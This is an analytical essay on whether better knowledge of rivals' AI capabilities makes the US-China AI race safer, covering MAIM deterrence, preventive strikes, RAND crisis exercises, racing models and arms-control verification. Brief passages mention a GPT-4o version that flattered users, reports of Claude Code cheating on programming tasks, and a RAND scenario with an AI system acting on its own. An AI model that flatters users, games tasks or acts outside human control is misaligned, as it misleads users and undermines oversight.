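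The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which a nuclear attack brings a devastating response. But under MAIM the attacker would act first, when a rival's project looks threatening. It would move up an "escalation ladder" from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then strikes on data centres, and finally threats to things unrelated to AI. The target would have a chance to back down at each stage.

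The proposal includes measures to make this less dangerous, such as direct communication between rivals, inspections, and building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Its main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems do AI research without human involvement.

Arnold's main objection is that neither government may be able to tell when its rival has crossed such a line. He imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud-computing service. In another scenario, they miss a new model design that needs few chips, and China gets superintelligence first. A rival also has a strong incentive to spread false information that makes it seem further behind, perhaps with the help of AI. If analysts discover the deception, they may trust even the rival's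 truthful statements less.

Fast AI progress makes this worse. Arnold doubts that spies could keep up if the final stage took days or hours. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, says a takeoff lasting months or years would probably give China time to notice and respond, though an unexpected breakthrough might still surprise it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) finds a red line at fully automated AI research unsatisfactory, even if rivals could see when it was crossed. By then, they may have very little time left to respond. A laboratory could also automate its research gradually, so that no single step seemed to justify an attack. Drawing the line earlier is difficult too, because a model trained to be a better programmer will probably also be better at AI research.

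MIRI also sees circular reasoning in the case for MAIM. Supporters say that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand inspections, but a state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation that it would need those inspections to detect. To avoid this problem, it would have to threaten something unrelated to the suspected project, which looks more like blackmail.

Even a well-aimed attack might achieve little. Developers save copies of a model during training and can return to an earlier one. According to MIRI, Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI draws on, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed progress without stopping it. In the game theory analysis in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path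 to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), mutual sabotage can similarly be a stable outcome, and the option of a preemptive strike makes the contest less stable.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, question whether a threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state loses its programme whether it gives in or is successfully attacked, so it may as well keep going and hope that the attack fails.

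The earlier rule helps to show how serious this objection is. Suppose a superintelligence programme would be worth 100 to its owner if it succeeded, and finishing it would cost 20. If rivals can stop it with probability *e*, the owner gives up only when (1 − *e*) × 100 is less than 20, so *e* must be above 80 per cent. A rival that is 90 per cent sure of the threat should attack whenever 0.9 × *e* × 100 is more than 10, so *e* need only be above about 11 per cent. Between 11 and 80 per cent, sabotage is worth attempting, but the threat of it does not deter the owner. To deter the owner in that range, the rival would have to threaten more than the programme itself, for instance with sanctions or military strikes on other targets, and so risk a bigger conflict.

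Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most of these complaints are about racing to superintelligence and would apply without MAIM, because poor intelligence about rivals and sudden breakthroughs would still tempt governments to attack. They think a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing the leaders' models. They argue that MAIM at least gives rivals a way to warn each other and stop at a lower level of escalation.

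They also argue that a threat can be useful without guaranteeing success. If a rival has to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, it has less left for research. If it refuses inspections and ignores smaller acts of sabotage, others will learn something about its intentions. They think red lines can be inexact, since the United States has deterred attacks on its power grid without saying precisely what would trigger a response. They expect a recursion to take months to years, which would leave time to act.

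Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the danger doesn't come from MAIM, since Israel bombed Iraq's reactor before anyone had written down a doctrine of preventive war against it. But a doctrine can change how often governments attack. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to become "more accepting" of efforts to disrupt a rival's superintelligence project, and a government that expects less condemnation faces a lower *C*. In the Debs and Monteiro model, a lower cost of attacking leads to more attacks on programmes that were never a threat. The inspections MAIM also calls for would reduce such mistakes, so whether MAIM makes the race safer depends heavily on whether the inspections or the wider acceptance of sabotage comes first. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the pressure of deterrence to produce the inspections, so the acceptance would probably come first.

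MIRI would rather draw the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, because outsiders can observe these. That would remove most of the false alarms about secret algorithms. It would also forbid much harmless AI, which would bother most governments more than it bothers MIRI, since MIRI wants to halt the development of superintelligence.

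### Officials in exercises

In its Day After AGI exercises, RAND has tested how people with policy experience reason about such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which participants advised the American president and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

The players first received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had approved a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the next turn, a leading American company announced that it had passed a performance threshold that it said amounted to AGI, and asked for direct government support.

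The participants therefore had to judge two technical claims, and they had reason to doubt both. A party leadership can order that AGI be built within a year without knowing whether this is possible, and a company that wants public money has an incentive to say it has succeeded. Predd and colleagues report that participants wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether such claims were true and whether being first would bring a lasting advantage.

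Their answers to that last question largely determined what they recommended. Participants who thought AGI would give its first owner a large advantage favoured more aggressive measures, some of which would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. They were also more willing to consider options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more likely. Those more worried about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

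These people had all read the same intelligence but disagreed about what the technology could do, a question that spies in Beijing could not have answered. The wish to bypass normal procedures is also worrying, because those procedures give sceptical agencies a chance to object, as the State Department's analysts did over Iraq.

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran another RAND scenario, Robot Insurgency, four times with a simulated meeting of the president's most senior security advisers. They report in *Infinite Potential* that the response depended on whom the participants held responsible. An adviser who mistakes an AI system acting on its own for a Chinese operation may recommend retaliation against a government that did nothing.

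An older experiment found less reason for concern. In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ran crisis games for players with at least ten years of national security experience, and randomly varied what they knew about a rival great power's use of AI. *Algorithmic Stability* reports that differences in the rival's AI capabilities had no observable effect on strategy. Both this result and RAND's may well be right, because the CSIS games treated AI as an aid to existing security institutions, while some RAND players thought the AI in their game could decide the whole rivalry.

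None of these exercises shows how often a real government would attack. Players don't face real consequences, and the designers chose the crisis. Girven, who also works at RAND, describes the aim more modestly as getting structured feedback in a field that is still largely speculative.

### How likely is an attack?

Most specialists who have studied the question expect no war. In *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War* (2025), Burdette, Mueller and colleagues examine six routes to war. According to RAND's summary, these include preventive war, accidents caused by AI, and bad advice from AI systems that leaders rely on. The researchers consider all six unlikely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and institutions and human oversight provide further checks.

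Rendall and colleagues add that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. This would make them less likely to start a preventive war, but also slower to notice the danger of losing control of AI. The first effect is less reassuring than it might have been a few years ago, because American leaders now routinely call AI a race that the country must win. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that cyberattacks would work, while missile strikes on data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power.

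Fearon's argument about nuclear deterrence affects both sides of the decision rule. If China could answer a strike on its data centres with nuclear weapons, or with steps that might lead to their use, *C* is very large. If AI can't disarm a nuclear power, a rival's superintelligence threatens much less than conquest, so *L* is smaller. In the table above, raising *C* from 10 to 40 stopped an attack after a single warning. Raising it to 60 would rule out an attack even if the threat were certain.

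History supports him. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before it could produce a bomb, and sounded out the Soviet Union about it. They held back, and China tested its first weapon in October 1964. Unlike the United States and China today, the states that have had their nuclear facilities bombed (Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025) had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

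Burdette and Demelash, who also think war over AGI is unlikely, see a state with a monopoly on AGI as the more likely attacker. The final version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, bases this on three scenarios. A state that already has AGI knows that it is possible and what it can do, so it has to guess less. It may also have better means of attack. Bas and Coe's earlier *Arms Diffusion and War* (2012) suggests that such a state has most reason to fight if its rival is likely to get the technology too and the balance of power would then undergo a large and lasting shift.

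However, Mueller points out in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that leaders act on their beliefs. If Chinese leaders came to believe that an American system could soon destroy their submarines and missile launchers, they would put *L* near its maximum, even if Fearon was right that no system could do so reliably. Even a large *C* might then seem acceptable. Brundage warns in the same collection that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent.

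RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that not knowing how large or near the danger is could make preventive action more tempting, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks. MIRI makes the same point about deterrence. A frightened government's choice may depend on whether it thinks attacking or waiting is riskier, and in 1914 several governments thought waiting was.

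The RAND study finds preventive attack most likely if leaders believe AI will be very powerful. The newsletter Import AI argues that this creates a dilemma for people who advise governments about AI. Explaining how much AI might change could make leaders more willing to attack, but keeping quiet would leave them unprepared, and they would probably hear about it from someone else anyway, perhaps during a crisis. It seems better for advisers to explain Fearon's argument along with the forecasts.

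A missile strike by one nuclear power on another's data centres would be extraordinarily dangerous, and the evidence suggests that it is very unlikely. Covert sabotage is more likely because it costs less, the attacker can deny it, and governments already do it to each other, as Stuxnet showed. The false-alarm problem is therefore most likely to appear first as a damaged training run or an unexplained failure in a data centre's cooling. The victim would then have to guess who did it, and might blame a rival for an ordinary fault.

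Fear of an American AI breakthrough could lead China to blockade Taiwan if the decision was already close. China disputes Taiwan's status and might consider a blockade for reasons unrelated to AI. Taiwan also makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a blockade would badly hurt American AI companies.

Mueller sorts the ways to avert attacks into three groups, each affecting a different part of the rule. Hardening data centres lowers *e*, threatening retaliation raises *C*, and reassurance or shared benefits reduce what the rival fears. But hiding a data centre to make it harder to hit also makes outsiders' estimates worse, threats of retaliation do little to deter sabotage that nobody can trace, and reassurance works only if the rival believes it.

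A government can also lower its own *L*, so that it has less reason to attack on thin evidence. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines this kind of resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to cripple and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, whoever gets AGI first. They compare this to the measures that steadied the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War, when each side could be confident that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike for it to respond. In the basic example, a government that cut its expected loss from 100 to 50 would raise its threshold for attack from 20 to 40 per cent, so a single warning with a 30 per cent chance of being right would no longer be enough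 to justify an attack.

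## Whether knowing a rival's capability makes a race safer

Better estimates would prevent some attacks on harmless programmes, but they could also make developers more reckless. A laboratory that learns how close its competitor is may decide that being careful would lose it the race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) were surprised to reach this conclusion from a simple model in *Racing to the Precipice*. They were concerned with accidents, in which a hastily built AI harms everyone, rather than war.

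### If the best score always wins

In the model, each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. A team with a capability of 2 that takes every precaution scores 1, so it loses to a team with a capability of 1.5 that takes none. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If it chose 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3.

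Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e* to a team, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two such teams know each other's capability and one is ahead by 0.3. If the weaker team drops all precautions, the stronger one can maintain a safety level of 0.3 and still finish first. It chooses that level, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, it could win while taking full precautions.

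If each team knows only its own capability, a strong team can be careful because it will probably win anyway, while a weak one takes risks. At an enmity of 1, a team sets its safety at half its capability, up to a maximum of 1, so it takes risks only if its capability is below 2. If capabilities range up to 10, the winner takes risks 4 per cent of the time, because both teams must be below 2. When capabilities are public, the winner takes risks whenever its lead is less than 1, which happens 19 per cent of the time.

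The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | Maximum capability | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 1 | 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

In the fourth row, public knowledge makes the race safer. Enmity is low, so a team that knows it is behind still gains something if its rival succeeds and has less reason to gamble. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share information in cases like this and to guard it in others, though they add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

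The column of zeros describes teams that don't know even their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. The column is of limited use now because developers can't forget what they have learned since.

The most doubtful assumption is that the team with the highest score always wins. Under this assumption, when two teams are level, even the smallest cut in safety decides the race, so each has a strong reason to make one. Real research involves luck, and a team slightly behind often wins.

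### Adding luck

Emery-Xu and colleagues keep most of this model but let the weaker side win sometimes. Two states have capabilities *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0 and μ, and choose safety levels *s*₁ and *s*₂ between 0 and 1. The performance of each is *k* = *x* − *s*. The first state wins with probability

*P*₁ = 1 / (1 + e^−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)).

The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race. If *m* is 0, the result is a coin toss. A state that leads by 0.5 in performance wins 62 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 88 per cent if *m* is 4 and 99 per cent if *m* is 10.

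Emery-Xu and colleagues write enmity as η. The first state's expected payoff is

*s*₁*P*₁ + (1 − η)*s*₂(1 − *P*₁),

where the first term is its own safe success and the second is what it gets from its rival's. More safety makes a victory worth more but less likely. As before, the states may know nothing, only their own capability (private information), or both capabilities (public information).

The payoffs can be worked through by hand when information is public and η is 1, so that each state cares only about its own safe success. The following numbers illustrate the model and are not results from the paper. Giving up a little safety raises a state's chance of winning at the rate *m* × *P* × (1 − *P*). Balancing this gain against the safety lost gives the best choice:

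*s* = 1 / (*m* × the rival's chance of winning),

or full safety if the formula gives more than 1.

When *m* is 4 and the states are equal, each has an even chance of winning and chooses a safety level of 1 / (4 × 0.5) = 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. If one state is ahead by 0.94, it wins with probability 0.75 and chooses 1 / (4 × 0.25) = 1, which is full safety. The laggard chooses 1 / (4 × 0.75) = 0.33. Disaster can happen only if the laggard wins, so the risk is 0.25 × 0.67, or about 17 per cent.

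The same calculation for other values of *m* gives:

| Decisiveness, *m* | Risk if the states are equal | Risk if one leads by 0.94 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 8% |
| 4 | 50% | 17% |
| 10 | 80% | 23% |

When *m* is 2, a gap makes the race more dangerous. Equal states gain too little from cutting corners to do it, but a state that is behind has less to lose by gambling. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of international technology races, similarly finds that the laggard gambles when the competitors are highly adversarial and it is fairly close to the leader, and that the shared risk then falls if it catches up.

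### Is public knowledge usually safer?

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that knowing a rival's capability makes a race safer, unless the race is very decisive (*m* is very high). When capabilities are public, states that are far apart find this out and compete less hard, but states that are close find that out too. If *m* is very high, the danger in close races outweighs the safety gained in the others. As *m* falls, close rivals quickly become more careful, because each gains less by cutting corners. When capabilities are private, much of the danger comes from weak states that gamble because they expect to be behind, and these states become more careful more slowly as *m* falls.

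In the paper's main comparison, with μ at 1.44 and η at 0.9, public information is safer when *m* is below 6 and private information is safer above that. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that having no information is always at least as safe as having private information, and that in both of these cases greater decisiveness increases risk unless the risk is zero.

There is reason to doubt the crossing point at 6, because the paper's formula for private information bases a state's chance of winning only on capability and luck. Strong states also choose more safety than weak ones, which narrows the difference in their performance and so changes their chances. The formula is exact only if *m* is infinite. A rough numerical solution of the same payoffs at *m* = 4, with the same μ and η, gives a risk of about 25 per cent with private information and 31 per cent with public information. Secrecy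 would then still be somewhat safer at a level of decisiveness where, according to the paper, openness is safer.

A simpler case shows where the difference comes from. Suppose each state is equally likely to be strong or weak, a strong state is 0.94 ahead of a weak one, *m* is 4 and η is 1. If each knows only its own strength, strong states choose a safety level of 0.92 and weak ones choose 0.43.

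| The two states are | Risk with private information | Risk with public information |
|---|---|---|
| Both strong | 8% | 50% |
| One strong, one weak | 15% | 17% |
| Both weak | 57% | 50% |
| Average | 24% | 33% |

Openness does the most harm when two strong states learn that neither is ahead. Each had been careful because it thought there was a good chance its rival was weak. Two weak states benefit a little from learning that they aren't behind.

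However, all these comparisons assume that a state with private information knows how likely each level of rival strength is, even though it doesn't know the actual level. This leaves out miscalculation, which is the main reason to want better information. Suppose, with *m* at 4 and η at 1, that one state is 0.94 ahead but both wrongly believe they are level. Each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the risk is 50 per cent. Learning the truth would lower it to 17 per cent. Now suppose they are level but both wrongly believe that one is 0.94 ahead. The state that thinks it is behind takes fewer precautions and usually wins, so the risk is about 62 per cent, and learning the truth would lower it to 50. But if each believes that it is the one ahead and that its rival knows this, both take full precautions, and learning the truth would raise the risk from zero to 50 per cent.

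The effect of publishing a capability depends on what rivals believed before. Publication reduces the danger if they wrongly thought the race was close, but increases it if they are level and each thought it had a comfortable lead.

### Four historical races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with four cases. In one, the missile race of the late 1950s, the real gap was large but secret, and the United States built up quickly because it thought it was behind. In another, most states without nuclear weapons know that they are far behind the nuclear powers, and nearly all of them accept the Non-Proliferation Treaty instead of racing.

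Where the gap was small, openness had the opposite effect. The Americans underestimated Soviet progress before Sputnik, and President Eisenhower made speed a high priority in the American satellite programme only after the Soviet launch in October 1957. An American launch failed that December, and the first success came in January 1958. South Africa, by contrast, hid its nuclear weapons programme and built six weapons by 1990 without provoking a race with its rivals or more than a moderate international response.

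The satellite race is a good example of public success leading to haste, but a failed satellite launch didn't threaten anyone's survival. South Africa is a weaker example because it had no close competitor in the model's sense. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate a mechanism, and four cases can't show how often it operates.

Their account of the atomic bomb is a more useful guide to decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and nobody could say whether extra effort would help. Scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments had a much clearer idea of what to build and how long it would take. American spending rose sharply, and the work became secret. The United States went ahead with the first test in 1945 even though some of its physicists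 still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, which their calculations had shown to be very unlikely.

### Is today's lead large?

Most published estimates put the American lead over China at four to nine months, but whether that is large depends on how much time safety takes. In the model, capability and safety have the same units, and a lead of 1 equals what a developer would gain by abandoning every precaution.

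If a developer leads by seven months and full precautions would delay it by three and a half, its lead is 2 in the model's units. With *m* at 4, η at 1 and public information, the leader can then be completely careful, and the risk is below 1 per cent. If full precautions would take 14 months, the lead is only 0.5 and the risk is about 40 per cent. Nobody yet knows how to make a very capable AI reliably safe, so nobody knows how long full precautions would take. The longer they would take, the closer today's race is in the model's terms.

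The leading American companies are probably closer in capability to one another than to their Chinese competitors. They can also study one another's released models, so the race among them may already resemble one between two strong states that know they are evenly matched.

### Would a small lead decide the race?

Emery-Xu and colleagues call decisiveness (*m*) hard to quantify, and nobody seems to have measured it for AI. They suggest that states which expect rapid, predictable progress probably believe decisiveness is high. Many people at the leading companies expect such progress. An intelligence explosion would make *m* very high. If models' abilities continue to depend partly on unexpected discoveries, or if rivals can quickly copy those abilities, a small lead will matter less.

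Fearon's doubts about a disarming first strike bear more on enmity (η) than on decisiveness. Even if a small lead did decide who got the most powerful AI first, losing would be less terrible for a country that could still deter an attack. In the model, this lowers η and makes both sides more careful. Exaggerated claims about what the winner will be able to do raise η and make both sides less careful, whatever they know about each other's progress.

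The basic model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but in AI the developer in second place could cause one too. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the winner contribute a share γ of overall safety and the loser the rest. Each state then benefits less from its own precautions. When the states know nothing, η is 0.9, and the winner and loser contribute equally, each state chooses a safety level 45 per cent lower, unless it would have chosen full safety anyway.

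### Attack, theft and repeated choices

Neither model allows a state to attack its rival. A laggard that learns it is too far behind to catch up might relax, as the models predict, or it might bomb the leader's data centres. So public knowledge of a large gap is less reassuring between hostile states than the 17 per cent in the example suggests.

The models also leave out theft, so in them a state can learn how capable its rival is without becoming more capable itself. Sharing methods has a different effect from sharing test results, because a laboratory that publishes its scores but keeps its methods secret still has a lead to protect. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models an ideal form of open source in which every laboratory publishes its findings at once. No laboratory can then get ahead, so none gains commercially from speed, and they slow down to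 the pace they would have agreed on together. Gan points out that real releases come late, are incomplete and also reach foreign rivals.

In both models each side chooses its safety level only once. Real developers can watch one another and respond, so transparency has a benefit that these models leave out. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose their speed continuously while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research. The companies can hold each other to a safe pace by threatening to race if the other does.

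The threat works less well if internal models stay hidden. Suppose safety advances at half the speed of a racing company, and a company can hide a new model for six months. If it secretly starts to race, it will be three months ahead of its rival by the time the rival finds out. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk of disaster is low, the companies won't keep to a safe pace however quickly they can detect cheating. When the risk is high enough, they can keep to it even if detection takes a long time. In between, they can keep to it only if detection is quick.

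*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives a more mixed answer. In its model, a company that stops developing can't start again, and its rival notices only after a delay. If the delay is long, each company may be afraid to stop first because the other would keep gaining on it for too long, so both can end up racing until disaster strikes. Faster detection removes this problem, but it also makes waiting for the other company to stop more attractive. If the companies only partly trust each other to be rational, an improvement in detection can at first eliminate an outcome in which both would have stopped early, though a further improvement restores it.

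A little experimental evidence shows how people behave when they can see a rival's choices. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who raced in pairs. A safe move took a player one step forward, while an unsafe move took them one and a half steps and brought a larger immediate payoff. But each unsafe move raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied.

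In one experiment, players were more likely to make an unsafe move after their opponent had made one. Those who were behind also tended to take more risks, though this result was only just statistically significant in one analysis and not in another. Both findings come from exploratory analyses done after the planned hypotheses had failed. For example, raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent did not significantly change how people played. The experiment didn't include a version with hidden moves, so it can't show whether secrecy would have made players more careful. It does suggest that a laboratory that sees a competitor cutting corners may do the same.

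### Kreps's case for a fast, visible race

Sarah Kreps is more hopeful about openness in her essay for the collection by Kreps and colleagues. She expects the most dangerous time to be the period before AGI arrives, when governments know that something important is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. The longer this period lasts, she argues, the more chances they have to misjudge one another. She therefore suggests that getting through this period quickly might be safer if rivals could follow each other's progress.

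Kreps assumes only moderate transparency, through published test results, information about models and visible signs of how much compute each developer uses. She doesn't ask companies to publish their models' weights or code. She also hopes that AGI itself would calm crises, because it could forecast how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade, and governments that used similar forecasts would misunderstand each other less. But that benefit would arrive only at the end of the race, and a government in a crisis might not trust a forecast from its rival's system or its own.

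Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that speed is itself a danger, because competitors cut corners to keep up. He writes that companies used to hold some models back for many months before release, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers a few days to a few weeks. He accepts that better testing methods explain part of the change, but if they explained all of it, companies should also be releasing fewer models with faults they already knew about or could easily have found. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and users reported that Anthropic's Claude Code was cheating on programming tasks.

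This is evidence of haste, but it doesn't show how much haste adds to the risk of a catastrophe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a more general reason to expect haste to increase that risk. When developers race, safety researchers have less time to study each level of AI capability before the next arrives. Competition also draws people and computing power away from safety research.

Gan's paper puts numbers on this argument. In its model, three competing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates the engineering of AI systems to AI that outperforms the best human scientists in every field. Under a common rule on how much compute they use for research, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 per cent to about 4 per cent. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.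 Whether the slower pace lowers the risk also depends on safety research making progress in the extra time. If researchers learned nothing and the danger came only from having the systems, a slower race would expose everyone to that danger for longer.

A race can also get faster without getting more dangerous. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk depending on the size of the market. A company with more resources can spend more on both speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more companies increases the risk, because the companies put a larger share into speed.

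### Separating speed from visibility

Kreps and Brundage disagree more about speed than about openness. Brundage also wants governments to agree on common safety standards and check that developers follow them. An example with invented numbers shows how much of Kreps's case depends on each part.

Suppose a slow race lasts ten years and a fast one lasts five. Suppose also that miscalculation has a 2 per cent chance of causing a war each year if rivals' capabilities are secret, and a 1 per cent chance if they are visible. A slow race carries a 5 per cent risk of a catastrophic accident, and a fast race carries a 20 per cent risk because the racers cut corners.

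| Race | Chance of avoiding war | Chance of avoiding an accident | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and secret | 82% | 95% | 22% |
| Fast and secret | 90% | 80% | 28% |
| Fast and visible | 95% | 80% | 24% |
| Slow and visible | 90% | 95% | 14% |

With these numbers, Kreps's fast and visible race is slightly worse than the slow and secret one. It would be better if speed raised the accident risk to less than about 18 per cent, rather than the assumed 20. It would be better than the slow and visible race only if that risk were below 10 per cent. Visibility helps at either speed, so most of what Kreps wants doesn't require a fast race.

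Her argument for speed also depends on how long the wait would otherwise be. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, though she thought systems with some of its properties might come sooner. Shortening a wait that long could remove many years of suspicion. Brundage expected computers to do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is right, accelerating could shorten the wait by a year or so at most, which in the example would reduce the chance of war by about 2 percentage points. Progress since then fits Brundage's timetable better than Kreps's, even if his turns out to be somewhat too early.

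The example treats each year of ambiguity as equally dangerous. This favors Kreps's argument, because a faster race would probably make each year more dangerous. Large, rapid shifts in power give a declining state more reason to attack, and intelligence about a rival goes out of date sooner when the rival's models improve quickly.

Kreps cites the early Cold War as a warning about uncertainty, and it is also a reason not to hurry. Brundage notes that Washington and Moscow took a long time to develop the ideas, diplomatic contacts and agreements that eventually made their rivalry more stable. The balance of power in AI might change within weeks or months, which would leave governments little time to do the same.

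Capabilities may also be hard to keep visible in a fast race. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to promote secrecy, since developers that are trying to win have more to hide. Kreps acknowledges that a state may put itself at a disadvantage by being open when its rival is not, and she suggests that China might see an advantage in secrecy. A government that speeds up hoping to reach clarity sooner could therefore end up in a fast and secret race, which has the highest risk in the table.

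## Transparency measures and what they would reveal

Rivals that want to know more about each other's capabilities have to agree on who may inspect what. Arms-control specialists use the term "verification" for checking a rival's statements or compliance without relying on its word. Governments found verification difficult with missiles, and there are good reasons to expect it to be harder with AI.

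### Enough to catch a cheat

States could save a great deal of money by agreeing to build fewer weapons, but such agreements are rare. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Coe and Vaynman mainly blame the need for monitoring. Monitoring has to reveal enough about a state's arming to assure others that the state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. Sometimes no level of monitoring does both. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors looking for hidden Iraqi weapons had to investigate the organisations that protected Saddam Hussein. In December 1998, American and British aircraft bombed some of those organisations.

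A hypothetical example shows how narrow the range of workable access can be. Suppose an agreement saves each side 8. A side that cheats gains 10 if nobody notices and loses 20 if inspectors catch it, so it will comply when its chance of getting caught is above one third. Full access would reveal secrets worth 15 to the side under inspection, and partial access would reveal a proportional share. Each side can therefore open at most 8/15 of its programme, or 53 per cent, before the secrets it reveals are worth more than the agreement saves.

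| Case | Access needed to deter cheating | Access each side can afford | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 33% | 53% | Yes |
| The secrets are worth 30 | 33% | 27% | No |
| Full access exposes cheating only half the time | 67% | 53% | No |

A government needs less access for inspectors if it learns a lot from its own satellites and spies, so good espionage can make a deal easier to reach.

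AI probably has both of the problems in the table. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain that the prospects for arms control depend on how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how deeply the technology is integrated into everything else a country does. Long-range rockets have few uses besides attacking distant targets and launching satellites, so an inspector who examines them learns little about anything else. But an inspector who visits a shipyard to count battleships also sees the other warships and the merchant vessels.

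In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. A data centre training a model to plan military operations looks the same as one training a coding assistant. An inspector would need access to both commercial and military secrets to tell them apart.

According to an article in War on the Rocks, some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting that they were about equal and could destroy each other, but a race that might leave one side with a lasting monopoly gives the likely winner less reason to hold back. This matters less if Fearon is right that AI won't overturn nuclear deterrence, because both sides would then stay vulnerable whoever wins.

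Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would enforce standards that make military AI recognisable, such as watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety protocols, without regulating AI in general. Companies might join because governments would pay more for compliant products, help with the cost of compliance and shut other suppliers out of valuable markets.

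The cartel could help an officer who needs to know whether an approaching drone is under AI control, but it would do much less to ease the fears behind the AI race. The system that worries governments most is an internal model that speeds up AI research, which would count as civilian until someone copied it to a military computer.

### Published results and required reports

Developers already publish a good deal about their models, and the law requires some of it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, issue a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but the public doesn't see these.

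A reader in Beijing therefore learns which dangers an American company tests for and how it describes its released models, but almost nothing about its internal models and little that would help anyone build a model.

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were trained with no more than that, so some of the world's strongest models may fall outside the definition. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that California's choices in carrying out the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state. One of the more important choices is presumably whether to update this threshold.

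The European Union requires earlier warning from developers that plan to offer a general-purpose model there. They must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model's training will exceed 10²⁵ operations. This is closer to what a worried rival wants to know, because the model may not exist yet. But the notice goes to the Commission rather than to rivals, and the rule doesn't cover a model that the developer keeps for its own use outside Europe.

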